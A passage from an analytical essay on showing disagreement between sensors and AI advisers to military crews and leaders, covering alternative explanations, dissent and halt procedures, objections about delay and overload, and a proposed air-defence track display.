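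A less combative approach is to list alternative explanations. Everett and colleagues tested an AI that gave five ranked diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, while physicians had to give three. The trial can't separate the effect of the list from that of the rest of the system. For a radar track, the list might include an airliner, a returning jet with a broken IFF and a decoy. Each entry needs an observation that would distinguish it from an attack. In the Vincennes case, altitude could distinguish an airliner from an attacker, but a straight approach and radio silence could not.

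### Challenge, halt and dissent

Subordinates may stay silent even when a display shows them conflicting evidence. Pogrebna and Paul report that participants in their nuclear-crisis workshop thought hierarchical cultures could silence dissent, and investigators of the Gettysburg shootdown found that the ship's crew did too little to challenge decisions. One remedy is to assign someone on each watch to check the most important claim against its original source and say aloud what contradicts it. Making this a routine duty keeps it from looking like disloyalty. The challenger needs a separate screen, because someone who relies on the captain's display will repeat its errors.

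Some crew members also need the right to halt an engagement. Whether halts do more good than harm depends on the share of alarms that are real. Suppose a crew member with this right stops 80% of mistaken shots but also 5% of correct ones. In the standoff, where 83 of 100 alarms are real, that person would stop about 14 mistaken shots and 4 correct ones. In a heavy missile attack, where 99 of 100 are real, they would stop about 1 mistaken shot and 5 correct ones. A halt should therefore last only a short, fixed time, and the commander should decide beforehand whether the crew fires or keeps holding when it ends.

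Militaries can operate the same equipment under very different procedures. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army's handling of Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's handling of Aegis as biased towards the human. They conclude that training and doctrine can reduce automation bias, but mishaps remain possible, especially under stress.

Dissent also has to reach the leader. The analyst's note about the school in Minab never reached the official target database. A dissent should be attached to the target or track itself, so that nobody can forward one without the other. The report to the leader should state which source disagrees, why, and what check would resolve the disagreement. It should also trace each claim to its origin. Otherwise three agencies that repeat one radar's alarm will look like three independent sources, and a chatbot's guess may look like an analyst's finding,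 as it did with the Chinese ship.

### Four objections

Showing disagreement takes time. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when they began with the AI, and the gap grew to 92 seconds among those who followed the instructions. Lu and colleagues found that second opinions slowed people down when they always appeared, but not when people could ask for them. A commander who is about to board a ship can spare an extra minute, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had only about a minute in total.

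Five AIs did no better than three, which supports the related worry that more advice can overload people. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that putting a human in front of a machine can add to the load on people under stress. She cites the Navy's F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because their corrections would make a crash more likely. A decision should have no second opinion if the machine is reliably better at it and the person has nothing to add.

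Leaders may also pick the source they like, as the workshop groups did with AI output. More sources make that easier. If sources are independent and each is right 70% of the time, the chance that at least one supports the wrong answer is 30% with one source, 66% with three and 83% with five. If the disagreement were hidden, whoever merges the scores would make the choice instead. A better protection is to set each source's weight before the crisis, based on its test record, and require leaders to give a reason for departing from those weights.

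The most serious objection is that showing disagreement could make a crew hesitate in a real attack. Two independent sensors with 95% hit rates will disagree about 9.5% of real threats, so a crew that always held fire when they disagreed would let nearly one in ten threats through for that reason alone. Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study did become less willing to follow correct advice when the advisers were divided. But disagreement only returns the probability of a threat to what it was before either sensor reported, and that may be high enough to justify firing. In the standoff it is 20%, which is enough if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. For a leader who thinks a mistaken retaliation is 100 times as bad as a failure to retaliate, even two independent alarms are not quite enough, because they give odds of only 90 to 1 that the threat is real. The nuclear two-sensor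 rule therefore suits the leader better than the battery crew.

### What the display should contain

The experiments above used film reviews, diagnoses and guesses about strangers, so a military would have to test any display on crews in exercises. With minutes to decide, a reasonable first version for a track in the standoff would be:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Each source, its condition and the age of its data | Radar: alarm, working, 5 seconds old. Infrared: silent, working, has searched this area |
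| Shared origins | The classifier's label and the altitude both come from the radar, so they count as one source |
| Judgement recorded before the label | Operator: probably friendly |
| Chance of a threat, and how it changes if one source is faulty | 20%; 83% if the infrared sensor is blind; 1.3% if the radar alarm is false data |
| Best innocent explanation and how to check it | Returning jet with broken IFF; ask the air base, about 40 seconds |
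| Dissent | Name, reason and source |
| Time left | 2 minutes 10 seconds until the last chance to fire |

The display should show the latest time the crew can fire, so they can see whether they have time for the check. Here they can call the air base and still have a minute and a half to act on the answer.

A crew with seconds to decide can't read that table. They need to see one of three words, "agree", "split" or "single", along with the action the commander has already chosen for that word and the time left. "Split" must mean that the second sensor scanned the area and detected nothing. If it was off, jammed or facing the wrong way, the display should show "single", because the chance of a threat in the standoff is 83% with a single reading and 20% with a split. Any crew member with contrary evidence should be able to call a hold with one agreed word. The commander must also decide what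 the system should do about a split in automatic mode, where it fires unless somebody stops it. If the chosen action is to hold, the software has to switch automatically to waiting for approval, since ten seconds may not be long enough for a person to notice the disagreement and intervene.
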